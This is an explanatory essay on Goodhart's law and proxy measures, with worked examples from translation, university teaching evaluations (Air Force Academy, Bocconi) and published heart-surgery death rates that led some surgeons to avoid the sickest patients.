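# Judging quality when evaluators and agents pursue different objectives: Goodhart's law and proxy measures

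## How two evaluators can reach opposite verdicts on the same work

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. It began as a remark about British monetary policy, and people now apply it wherever numbers are used to judge performance, including in schools, hospitals, companies and AI training. Evaluators can seldom observe what they care about, so they use a proxy measure. They also care about different things. For both reasons, the same work can rank near the top for one evaluator and near the bottom for another.

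A hypothetical translation agency ranks its forty translators by pages finished per week, and one translator comes first. A publisher that buys the agency's translations has a reviser compare sample pages with the originals and count the corrections. The same translator comes thirty-sixth when ranked by fewest corrections per page. The agency wants to promote her and the publisher wants somebody else, though both judged the same texts.

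The translator is the *agent*, the person, organisation or AI system whose work somebody judges. The agency and the publisher are *evaluators*, since each chooses a measure and acts on the verdict. The *target* is what an evaluator wants more of. The agency wants usable text soon, and the publisher wants the translation to preserve the book's meaning. A *measure* is the number an evaluator uses to judge the agent, and a *proxy* is a measure that stands in for a hard-to-observe target. Pages per week and corrections per page are proxies.

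Evaluators can easily confuse a proxy with its target. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) use separate terms for them in tests of AI systems. A criterion is the aspect of an answer that makes it good, such as correctness or fluency, and a metric is the mathematical function that puts a number on that criterion. They warn that an evaluator who confuses the two may lose the ability to ask whether the metric suits its purpose.

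*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality its users say it measures. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) argues that a valid measure must be causally linked to that quality, not just correlated with it. He imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces marks for the number of questions asked. Before the announcement, the teacher could infer something about learning from that number. Afterwards, students have a reason to ask questions that get in the way of learning. So a measure can lose its validity when it is put to a different use.

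Evaluators sometimes reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the target. A *contested target* is one on which reasonable evaluators disagree, so no single measure settles who is better. Some publishers want a translation to keep every clause of the original, and others want a book that reads as though its author had written it in the new language. Manheim's main example is education, where people want satisfying lives, readiness for work, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens. These outcomes are slow to appear and often conflict. He also describes a committee whose members have incompatible goals, and points out that there may be no measure that correlates positively with all of those goals. More data would not resolve their disagreement. The members would agree only in cases of *dominance*, where one agent is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at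 least one. For example, the agency and the publisher would both prefer a translator who delivered more pages and needed fewer corrections than a colleague.

### Campbell, Goodhart and the sentence about targets

The idea has at least two independent origins. One is the work of the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who was interested in what happens to social statistics when governments act on them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his law that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's example was the achievement test, which is a decent guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching but a worse one once the purpose of teaching is to raise scores.

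In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a central bank might see that the stock of money and total spending move together, and try to steer spending by holding the money stock down. Banks and borrowers could then find other ways to lend and pay, and the old relation would stop holding. Goodhart has since said, in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

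Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first depends on what counts as publication. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) postdates Goodhart's remark, but Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Jeff Rodamar, who has argued for Campbell's priority, points to formulations as early as 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant also think Campbell arguably has precedence. The two men described somewhat different problems, since Campbell wrote about people who corrupt an indicator and Goodhart about an inference that fails when the rules change. Manheim calls Goodhart's point a precursor of the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that relations in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

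The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about audit in British universities. She credits Hoskin (1996), who had stated the law a year earlier in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* as the rule "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". This claim is much broader than Goodhart's. He wrote that statistical relationships tend to break down when they are used for control, whereas Strathern's sentence implies that any measure goes bad as soon as anybody aims at it. Carro and colleagues, like many other writers, quote her sentence as Goodhart's law.

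### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Whether a measure fails depends on how the evaluator uses it and on who is being evaluated. Building on Garrabrant's 2017 list, Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They write G for the target and M for the measure. In the simplest setting, the evaluator accepts only cases in which M is above some threshold. How much these failures matter depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard somebody pushes the measure up, either by selecting among agents or by agents changing what they do.

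Random error alone can produce the regressional effect. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error e. A case with a very high M probably has both a high G and a positive e, so when an evaluator picks cases for their high M, their G is lower than their M on average. If G and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then a case that scores 4 on M has an expected G of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the simplest and also the most fundamental, because every inexact measure produces it.

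Extremal failure occurs when a proxy that tracks the goal over the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values. Skill at basketball rises with height over the range coaches normally see, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. An evaluator may have fitted too simple a curve to the ordinary cases, where the curvature was too slight to notice. Or the relation itself may change at a boundary, so that G = M + x up to some value a, and G = M + y beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a reading near the top of the scale goes with more damage than the ordinary relation would predict. If the proxy is merely noisy, a higher score is still better on average, but past a boundary it may be worse.

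In both of these cases the evaluator only selects among things as they are, whereas the causal mechanism begins when the evaluator intervenes. Someone who builds windmills wherever a model predicts high wind speeds will, with enough windmills, slow the wind and invalidate the model, even if they understood the original relation perfectly. In the crudest version, a teacher alters the marks in the register, which raises M and leaves G unchanged. A subtler version involves two tests whose results correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. Training the whole class in test-taking changes that shared cause, so a pupil's result on one test is likely to be a poorer guide to their result on the other. Causal failures can be recognized because they disappear if the evaluator selects cases that already score high instead of trying to raise scores.

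The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the effect of rewarding an agent for a measure, M, by adding M to the agent's old goal. The agent then has reason to look for causes of M that the evaluator ignored or assumed were constant. Their example is the cobra effect, named after a story they consider historically doubtful, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Raising a measure by means that do not serve its target is called *gaming*. Agents can also do harm without any reward if they know which measure the evaluator will use and arrange for the cases that suit them to score well on it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the case closest to Campbell's law.

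An agent can respond to a reward without cheating. Economists model agents who shift effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. AI researchers have proved theorems about which pairs of reward functions (the scoring rules used to train AI) allow one score to rise while the other falls.

### The best of a thousand

Noise and selection are enough to make two evaluators pick different winners. Suppose 1,000 agents are scored on two measures, A and B. Scores on each are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The top score on A averages about 3.24. An agent's expected score on B is 0.6 times its score on A, so the winner on A has an expected score of 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94 on B. About 2.6 per cent of agents, or 26 of the 1,000, would score higher than that on B.

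If the evaluator who uses B has twenty places to fill, the best agent on A will more often than not fail to get one, even though nobody has gamed either measure. The same is true of the best agent on B when the evaluator who uses A has twenty places to fill.

More optimisation pressure widens the gap between the winner's score on A and its expected score on B. Among 10 agents, the winner on A averages 1.54 on A and can expect 0.92 on B, a shortfall of 0.62. Among 1,000 agents, the winner averages 3.24 on A and can expect 1.94 on B, a shortfall of 1.30. Since the expected score on B also rises, an evaluator who cares about B but can see only A should still choose the highest scorer on A, without counting on an equally high score on B.

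That advice makes it awkward to count the regressional mechanism as an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, but here an extra point on A goes with an extra 0.6 of a point on B at the top of the range just as in the middle. A was already an imperfect guide to B, and using it did not make it worse. If the law covers this case, it seems to cover every choice made on incomplete information, and people already know that such choices are imperfect.

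In defence of keeping it, Manheim rightly points out that a measure correlates less closely with the goal once an evaluator looks only at high scores. In the example, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.6 to about 0.27 among the top 5 per cent on A. But this happens because the A-scores in this group lie close together. The rule for predicting B from A has not changed, so the objection stands on the wording of the law. The better defence is a practical one, that every selection on an imperfect measure brings a regressional shortfall, and an evaluator has to know its size before blaming anybody for the rest. If the best agent on A scores 1.9 on B, there is nothing to explain, but a score of −1 would need explaining because chance would produce one that low less than once in a thousand times.

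Selection can rarely explain why one evaluator calls work excellent and another calls it poor unless their measures, A and B, are weakly correlated. The best agent on A falls below the average on B only about one time in a hundred when the correlation is 0.6, but more than a third of the time when it is 0.1.

The organisational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued in 1994 that an organisation's measures of performance tend to correlate weakly with one another, so a company can succeed by one measure and fail by another. They called their theory the *performance paradox*, because organisations keep control while not knowing exactly what performance is. Part of their explanation is that measures become less able to distinguish between performers over time. Batting averages in baseball converged over the twentieth century as players improved and clubs got better at choosing them.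 Test scores can converge in a similar way when teachers work on them at the expense of teaching, but without the improvement. Managers respond by introducing new measures. In surveys that Meyer and Gupta cite on how firms judged capital spending, the share focusing on internal rates of return rose from 13 per cent in 1959 to 86 per cent in 1988, while the share using accounting measures fell from 50 to 12 per cent.

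Managers also have little use for a new measure that repeats an old one. If they add measures to get different information, their choices partly explain the weak correlations, and a low correlation between two measures doesn't prove that either is bad.

### Four explanations of a low score

The publisher ranked the translator thirty-sixth of forty, which could have at least four explanations. She may be worse at what the publisher wants, she may be good at something else, she may be gaming the agency's measure, or the low score may be noise. Each explanation predicts something different about what the publisher would find if it looked further.

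If she lacks the skill, asking for accuracy should change little. If she is given a chapter, an extra week and an instruction to stay close to the original, the reviser will still find plenty to correct.

If the translator has another aim, the corrections should drop as soon as she has reason to avoid them. Perhaps she translates freely because she thinks this serves readers better, and the reviser marks every departure as an error. A commenter on *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, a LessWrong post about what people can learn about future AI from systems they can already study, made the same point about groups. The commenter (apparently Qiaochu Yuan, judging by another participant's reply) wrote that "it's easy to judge a group as being bad at doing stuff" when the group is not optimising for that stuff, and treated it as a separate question whether the group does well at what its founders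 wanted.

The remark is correct but rather too convenient, because anyone can redescribe a failure afterward as success at some other aim. It is persuasive only if there is separate evidence of the aim, such as the translator having said beforehand that she would translate freely, or readers who know nothing of the dispute finding her versions unusually good. Even then, the publisher may be right to hire someone else, because having a different aim clears her of incompetence but doesn't make her useful to an evaluator who wants a literal text.

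Gaming puts the high score in doubt. If the agency pays by the page, a translator can widen the margins, or run the book through translation software and send the result on unread. Her high score is then wrong even by the agency's own aim, which was to get usable text. This differs from an honest difference of aims, where a translator who works quickly and freely does serve the agency. The agency can detect gaming by checking whether her page count rose while her word count stayed flat after it began paying by the page. It can also check her work against a measure she did not know about, such as how many hours its editors spend repairing her texts.

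Noise is often a likely explanation. The reviser may have read only three pages, from the hardest chapter, on a bad day. Having a second reviser read thirty other pages would show how much of the ranking holds up. People near the bottom of any noisy list are more likely than others to have been unlucky, and those near the top to have been lucky, so a second reading should move some of them towards the middle. Machine-learning researchers deal with the same problem by choosing a model on one set of data and estimating its quality on held-out data.

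The four accounts can also be true together. A translator in a hurry makes more mistakes, prefers loose renderings because they are quicker, and may be assigned a severe reviser in the same month. It makes sense to check for noise first because it is usually the easiest to check, and because the tests for the other three all compare one score with another, which is of little use while the scores vary at random.

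## Professors judged by exam results, student ratings and later courses

Universities judge teaching by exam results and, more often, by the ratings students give near the end of a course. They could also look at how a professor's students do in later courses that build on the first. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared all three measures for the same professors at the US Air Force Academy. One calculus professor ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in the course, but last for how the students did in later courses.

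### Random assignment at the Air Force Academy

At most universities students choose their professors, which makes results hard to compare. If the strongest students all sign up with one professor, their marks will be high even if the teaching is poor. Researchers can adjust for earlier grades, but not for motivation that nobody recorded. Results in later courses can also mislead, since students who struggled may drop the subject and be missing from the data. These problems can cause large errors. When the economist Jesse Rothstein applied common statistical models to school data, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their pupils' fourth-grade scores, which those teachers could not have influenced.

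The Academy's registrar assigns students to sections, so students cannot choose their professors and professors cannot improve their results by avoiding weak students. An algorithm spreads female students evenly across the sections of a course, then male recruited athletes, then everyone else, and the assignment within each group is random. Everyone takes about thirty core courses, and a student who did badly in Calculus I must still take Calculus II and six engineering courses, even with a humanities major. Carrell and West had records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, in 2,820 sections of about 20 students each, with 421 professors.

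They checked that the assignment was random. For each section, they drew 10,000 imaginary sections of the same size from the students on the course and looked at where the real section fell among them. They ran two sets of 80 statistical tests, with one failure in the first set and three in the second. Chance alone would produce about four in each. Professors of the later courses also had no measurable effect on marks in the earlier one, so Rothstein's impossible result did not recur.

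The marks are comparable too. All professors on a core course follow the same syllabus and give the same exam. In calculus, one professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on. Calculus professors also could not set their own graded quizzes during the study, so they could not favour their own students by marking generously. Carrell and West concentrate on calculus for that reason.

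### Two value-added scores for each professor

A teacher's *value-added* is the teacher's estimated effect on students' results, after allowing for the students' starting points. Carrell and West estimate two such effects for every introductory calculus professor, using a pair of equations that share the same basic form:

mark = what the student's background predicts + professor's effect + section's effect + everything else

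Background includes scores on the SAT (the US college admission test), school record, fitness and the average ability of classmates. The first equation uses marks in introductory calculus, and the professor's effect on those marks is *current* value-added. The second uses marks in later courses that require calculus, and the introductory professor's effect on those marks, after allowing for who taught the later course, is *later* value-added. A section's effect is whatever one class shares that would not follow the professor to the next class, such as a lively group of students. The researchers can separate the professor's effect from the section's because most professors taught several sections.

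Both kinds of value-added have a standard deviation of about 0.05. A student whose professor is one standard deviation above average on current value-added can therefore expect a calculus mark 0.05 standard deviations higher, or about half a point on an average mark of 78. The effect on later courses, which somebody else teaches, is about as large.

Effects this small are hard to measure for an individual professor. For a professor with seven sections of twenty students, the published variances imply that only about a quarter of the variation in adjusted average calculus marks is due to the professor, and the rest comes from differences between sections and individual students. The professor who ranked last for students' later learning may well have been poor at promoting it, but was probably also unlucky. Carrell and West partly correct for this with shrinkage, which moves each professor's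 estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data.

Among these shrunken estimates, the rank correlation between current and later value-added is −0.68. Student ratings have a rank correlation of 0.36 with current value-added and −0.31 with later value-added. The pattern holds for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report, including the one about how much students learned. By contrast, professors with more than three years of teaching at the Academy were 0.79 standard deviations lower on current value-added than less experienced colleagues, and 0.66 higher on later value-added.

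Carrell and West go further than their main model supports when they conclude that professors who excel at raising current results "harm the follow-on achievement" of their students. The model directly estimates the covariance between professors' effects on current and follow-on achievement at −0.0004, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. This estimate corresponds to a correlation of about −0.15, but the interval includes every correlation from −1 to 1.

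The gap between −0.15 and −0.68 seems to come largely from the shrinkage. Sections that do well in calculus also do well later, and the model's section effects for the two courses are almost perfectly correlated. When a professor's students do well in both courses, the model therefore attributes much of the result to the sections, but when they do well in only one, it attributes more to the professor. In a rough calculation from the published variances, again for professors with seven sections of twenty, a true correlation of −0.15 becomes one between −0.5 and −0.6 among the shrunken estimates. The findings on ratings and experience use the same estimates, so shrinkage may also explain part of their mirror-image pattern.

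It is safer to conclude only that introductory professors affect later results and that results in their own course are a poor guide to how much. Carrell and West estimate the share of a current gain that carries over at −0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while a study of schoolteachers that they cite found that about a fifth persists into the following year. In their 2008 working paper, which covered more subjects, they called the effects "quite heterogeneous across subjects" and found that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement.

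### Drill and foundations

Carrell and West say they can only speculate about why current results are such a poor guide. All professors on a course see the exam in advance, so each must decide how much time to spend on the material it tests. Less experienced professors may stick closely to that material, while others teach more broadly. Alternatively, students who did well with a professor who taught to the test may overrate their ability and study less afterwards. Students with disappointing marks may also work harder later to make up for them, in which case later value-added would partly reward bad teaching.

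*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a standard economic model for the time-allocation explanation, in which an agent divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model both can happen, because a reward for one task also draws effort away from the others.

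Suppose a professor has ten hours to divide between exam drill and the foundations of the subject. An hour of drill adds 2 marks to each student's exam score, and an hour on foundations adds 1. In the later course, drill adds nothing and an hour on foundations adds 2 marks.

| How the ten hours are spent | Marks gained in the exam | Marks gained in the later course |
|---|---|---|
| All drill | 20 | 0 |
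| Half and half | 15 | 10 |
| All foundations | 10 | 20 |

Each hour moved from drill to foundations lowers the exam result by one mark and raises results in later courses by two. A professor who earns a bonus for exam marks and cares about nothing else will spend all ten hours on drill. On a fixed wage, the same professor has no financial reason to prefer either, and even slight concern for the students' future would be enough to favour foundations. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good objective measure of one task is available. The case for rewarding an easily measured task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure.

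Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. Risk is the noise in a measure, and distortion is the extent to which it rewards the wrong mix of effort. The usual way to express alignment, the opposite of distortion, is to draw what the measure rewards and what the evaluator values as two arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them. The exam's arrow is (2, 1), for drill and foundations, and the later course's is (0, 2). The cosine is the sum of the products divided by the product of the lengths:

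(2 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × 2) = 2 / 4.47 ≈ 0.45

A cosine of 1 would mean that the exam rewards effort in exactly the proportions the evaluator wants, and a cosine of 0 would mean that rewarding professors for exam results does not improve students' performance in the later course.

Suppose the professor no longer has a fixed ten hours but chooses how much to work, and each task costs half the square of the effort put into it. If the professor receives a bonus of *b* for each exam mark, they put 2*b* into drill and *b* into foundations, at a total cost of 2.5*b*². Marks in the later course rise by 2*b*. If the evaluator values each of those marks at 1 and has to compensate the professor for the effort, the net benefit is 2*b* − 2.5*b*². It peaks at 0.4 when *b* is 0.4, and above 0.8 the bonus is worse than having none. An evaluator who could reward foundations directly would get a net benefit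 of 2. The exam bonus therefore achieves at most a fifth of what is possible, which is the square of the cosine of 0.45. Noise in the exam would lower the best bonus further if the professor dislikes risk.

The ten-hour example also shows why the correlation at the Academy is not enough to determine whether professors face a trade-off. If professors were equally skilled and differed only in how they split their time, exam results and later results would be perfectly negatively correlated. But skill also varies, and a professor who gets 50% more out of each hour will do better on both measures than a colleague who splits the time the same way. With enough variation in skill, the correlation could be zero or positive even though every professor can raise exam marks only by reducing later learning.

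### Bocconi and the students' point of view

Bocconi University in Milan, a more ordinary institution, provides a similar natural experiment. Students who entered in 1998 took a fixed sequence of compulsory courses, and the university randomly assigned them to classes separately for each course. In *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) estimated 230 class effects from students' marks in other compulsory courses taken at the same time or later. They then removed the part of those effects explained by class size, classmates and the teacher's recorded characteristics.

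Braga and colleagues call what remained teacher effectiveness, and it had a standard deviation of 0.086 in students' later marks. The average gap between the best and the worst teacher of a course was 0.23 standard deviations, or about 3 per cent of the average grade. In another version of the paper from the same year, this gap was about 0.43. A gap between extremes is especially sensitive to noise, so the standard deviation is more reliable, although it also includes some estimation error.

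Students gave lower ratings to teachers who were more effective, as measured by results in later courses. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective were rated about half a standard deviation lower for overall teaching quality, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. When Braga and colleagues instead measured effectiveness by marks in the teacher's own course, its relation to ratings was positive. However, those marks were negatively related to effectiveness as measured by later results, and this relation was statistically significant.

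That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' papers, and a coordinator checked only for large differences between classes. A lenient marker would have looked effective in the current course without teaching students more, which could not have happened in calculus at the Academy. The Bocconi results are therefore stronger evidence about ratings than about teaching to the test. They also give some reason to doubt that students of bad teachers simply work harder afterwards, since adjusting for students' earlier grades made little difference to the estimates.

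Braga and colleagues explain the ratings with a model in which students care about their marks but dislike effort. Pure drill gives every student the same mark, *x*, for no effort. Under real teaching, the mark depends on the student's effort, *e*, which lowers the satisfaction of a student of ability η by *e*²/2η. If each unit of effort produces one mark (a simplification of their model), the student's best choice is *e* = η, which yields a mark of η and net satisfaction of η/2.

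Let *x* be 20. A student of ability 30 gets 30 marks from real teaching and is left with satisfaction of 15, but gets 20 marks from drill and is left with satisfaction of 20. Such a student would give a higher rating to the teacher who drills, despite getting a lower mark. Only students with an ability above 40 would prefer real teaching. Under this model, ratings should be a better guide to teaching in able classes. At Bocconi, ratings were closer to effectiveness in classes where more students had high scores on the admission test.

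Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire asked about the whole course. This shows that mood affects ratings, but not that students rate the better teachers lower because they dislike effort.

A university could reply that it wants satisfied students, though Braga and colleagues doubt that many people see this as the purpose of higher education. Ratings measure satisfaction fairly directly but are much less suitable for measuring learning.

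### Later courses are proxies too

Marks in later courses measure lasting knowledge better than marks in the current course, but most students want an education for what comes after university. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2016), in *The Impact of College Teaching on Students’ Academic and Labor Market Outcomes*, linked Bocconi's records to tax data and estimated each teacher's effect on students' grades and earnings. The two effects were "only mildly positively correlated". An evaluator who replaced current exams with later ones would still often miss the teachers who raise earnings most.

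The best-known evidence in favour of test scores comes from schools. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school records from a large American city to tax records. They found that having a teacher one standard deviation higher in test-score value-added for a single grade raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1.3 per cent. Pupils were not randomly assigned to teachers, but the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and checked their results using teachers' moves between schools. A teacher's effect on test scores usually fades within a few years, yet value-added can still predict pupils' earnings as adults.

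Carrell and West's result is consistent with this, since an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds may reward the same teaching that helps pupils in adult life, while a calculus exam that the professor has already seen may not. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff also studied a period in which teachers had little to gain from high value-added, and they warned that the measure might become less informative if schools used it to evaluate teachers. Teachers paid by test scores would have the same incentive as the professor with the exam bonus.

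Even when test scores predict adult outcomes, they can leave out much of what teachers do. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) estimated the effects of ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina on test scores and on a behaviour index made up of absences, suspensions, course grades and repeated years. The two effects were only weakly correlated. Teachers' effects on behaviour better predicted whether pupils would finish high school, and using both measures let Jackson predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as using test scores alone. If an evaluator dismissed a teacher with average test-score effects, the school might lose someone unusually good at keeping pupils in education.

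*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) closely resembles Carrell and West's study, but its finding on exams conflicts with their headline claim. It used students whom the US Naval Academy had randomly assigned to instructors, and separated marks on common exams from the grades instructors gave at their own discretion. Instructors who raised common exam scores also raised results in the next course, while those who graded leniently lowered them. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is, and they reject teaching to the test as the explanation. Their exam finding is still compatible with the very wide interval around the covariance in calculus, but it makes it harder to treat current exam results as harmful in general.

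### What an evaluator who wants both can do

Choosing between two professors is easy when one does better on every measure by more than the noise. When exam results and later learning conflict, the evaluator has to decide how many exam marks a later mark is worth. In the ten-hour example, teaching foundations is the better use of time if a later mark is worth more than half an exam mark. If the two count equally, foundations produce 30 marks in total, compared with 20 for drill.

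A professor may spend no time on foundations even when the cosine is high. For this evaluator, an hour of drill is worth 2 marks and an hour of foundations is worth 3, and the cosine between (2, 3) and the exam's (2, 1) is 0.87. But a professor with exactly ten hours and a bonus for exam marks would spend all of them on drill, because an hour of drill adds more exam marks. When time is fixed and each hour is as productive as the last, the professor's choice depends only on which task the measure rewards more.

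The evaluator can change the exam. Carrell and West point to a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to pay teachers by their students' ranks within comparable groups and to use entirely new questions each time, so that teachers gain nothing by coaching students on old ones. If an hour of drill added 1 mark on the new exam and an hour of foundations added 2, the professor with the bonus would switch to foundations, and the exam's cosine with the later course would rise from 0.45 to 0.89. If a professor's students scored high on the old exam but lost their lead when the questions changed, drill would be the likely reason for their earlier high scores.

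Alternatively, the evaluator can split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that one teacher could teach basic skills and another higher-level thinking, so that rewarding basic skills would not draw anyone away from higher-level thinking. At a university, one instructor might teach exam classes for a bonus while another teaches the foundations on a fixed wage.

A professor's effect on students' results in later courses is hard to use for ranking individual professors. The results arrive at least a term late, the method needs compulsory follow-on courses and near-random assignment of students, and a professor with seven sections provides too little data for a precise score. But a university can pool data on many professors over several years to test whether its exams and ratings predict later learning at all. If the ratings don't, the university can still use them to measure student satisfaction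 and leave them out of decisions about who teaches well.

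## Heart surgeons judged by published death rates

Unlike professors at the Air Force Academy, who could not choose their students, surgeons can often decline a patient. A surgeon whose death rate is public can lower it by operating better or by turning away the people most likely to die. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. Fewer patients then died after the operation. This does not show that people with heart disease were better off, and one large study found that the sickest of them did worse.

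### What the two states published

New York's Department of Health set up its reporting system for heart surgery in 1989. The system's goals, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*, include helping hospitals and doctors improve their results and helping patients make better decisions. The department first released death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. In November 1992, the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council (PHC4) published rates for hospitals and surgeons together. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) note in *Is More Information Better?* that many private insurers and groups of large employers also use published death rates when choosing doctors and hospitals for their networks.

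A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who take the sickest patients, so both states published a risk-adjusted rate. To calculate one, analysts use patients' records to estimate how the chance of dying depends on age, other illnesses and so on. They add up these chances for one surgeon's patients, which gives the number of deaths to expect from an average surgeon. Then:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × the state's average death rate

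If four patients die where the model predicts five, and the state average is 3 per cent, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 4/5 × 3 = 2.4 per cent. IPRO's *Public report and risk adjusted mortality*, which explains New York's figures for sepsis, calls such a rate the best estimate of what a hospital's mortality would have been with the statewide mix of patients. This is only roughly true, because the ratio compares a surgeon with the average surgeon on the patients the surgeon treated. A surgeon who is average with easy cases and poor with hard ones will look average as long as the hard ones go elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues suspect that this gives weaker surgeons a particular reason to avoid sick patients.

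The number of operations behind a grade can also be small. Pennsylvania's reports graded a surgeon's mortality as higher than expected, as expected or lower than expected, and a grade required at least 30 bypass operations, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*. If each patient has a 3 per cent risk of dying, a surgeon has a 40 per cent chance of completing 30 operations without a death. If the risk is twice as high, the chance is still 16 per cent.

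### A surgeon who refuses ten patients

Suppose a surgeon of average skill has 100 patients. Ninety have a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery. The other ten have a true risk of 20 per cent, but the formula puts it at 12 per cent because the database does not record everything that makes them frail. Without surgery, their risk of dying would be 35 per cent.

| | Deaths after surgery | Expected deaths after surgery | Observed / expected | Deaths among all 100 patients |
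|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.27 | 3.8 |
| Refuses the ten | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 5.3 |

If the state average is 2.5 per cent, refusing the ten patients lowers the surgeon's published death rate from 3.2 to 2.5 per cent, but on average 1.5 more people die. The surgeon is no better at surgery, and the published rate excludes the extra deaths because it covers only patients who had operations.

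A patient raises the surgeon's ratio if their true risk divided by their predicted risk is higher than the surgeon's ratio for everyone else. That ratio is 1.00 here, so a patient with a predicted risk of 12 per cent makes the surgeon look worse if their true risk is higher. Surgery still gives the patient a better chance of survival if their true risk is below 35 per cent, so the surgeon's score and the patient's survival conflict between 12 and 35 per cent. Above 35 per cent, refusing to operate helps both, so a refusal alone is not evidence of gaming.

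Dranove and colleagues argue that a surgeon who fears bad publicity may avoid sick patients even if the formula is right on average, because sick patients' results vary more. This argument is weaker when surgeons are judged by a ratio, which varies less when it is based on more expected deaths. If the formula correctly gave the ten patients a 20 per cent risk, operating on them would reduce the standard deviation of the surgeon's ratio from 0.74 to 0.48. But a surgeon may still avoid them because he distrusts the formula or worries more about the number of deaths than the ratio.

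### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Studying what happened to patients whom surgeons refused requires a group that surgeons did not pick. Dranove and colleagues used about 1.77 million elderly Medicare patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Bypass surgery is a common treatment after a heart attack, but a surgeon's report card should have almost no effect on who has a heart attack. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the reports began with the change in other states over the same years. They made the same comparison for about 968,000 bypass patients.

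The study measured illness by what hospitals had spent on a patient in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994 this figure fell by 7.0 per cent for bypass patients in the two reporting states and rose by 0.1 per cent elsewhere. For heart attack patients it rose by similar amounts in both places, 8.5 and 9.4 per cent. So bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier in 1994 than in 1990, although heart attack patients there were not.

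With the reports in place, the overall share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 per cent. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Bypass rates hardly changed among the 29 per cent who had. These sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon instead of operating, with the rate falling by 1.5 to 1.7 points from a base of 8.8 per cent.

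In the year after their heart attack, sicker patients in the reporting states had a readmission rate for heart failure about 2.1 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in other states, and a rate for another heart attack about 0.4 points higher. Their mortality was 0.8 points higher if the researchers counted the effect of New York's reports from 1993, but not significantly higher if they counted it from 1991. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

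The finding about sicker patients is more secure than the one about patients in general. When the researchers allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own underlying trend, the average increase in heart failure readmissions fell from 0.50 points to 0.01, but the gap between sicker and healthier patients stayed at about 2.3 points. But only two states published reports, so anything else that changed the care of sick patients there at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the reports.

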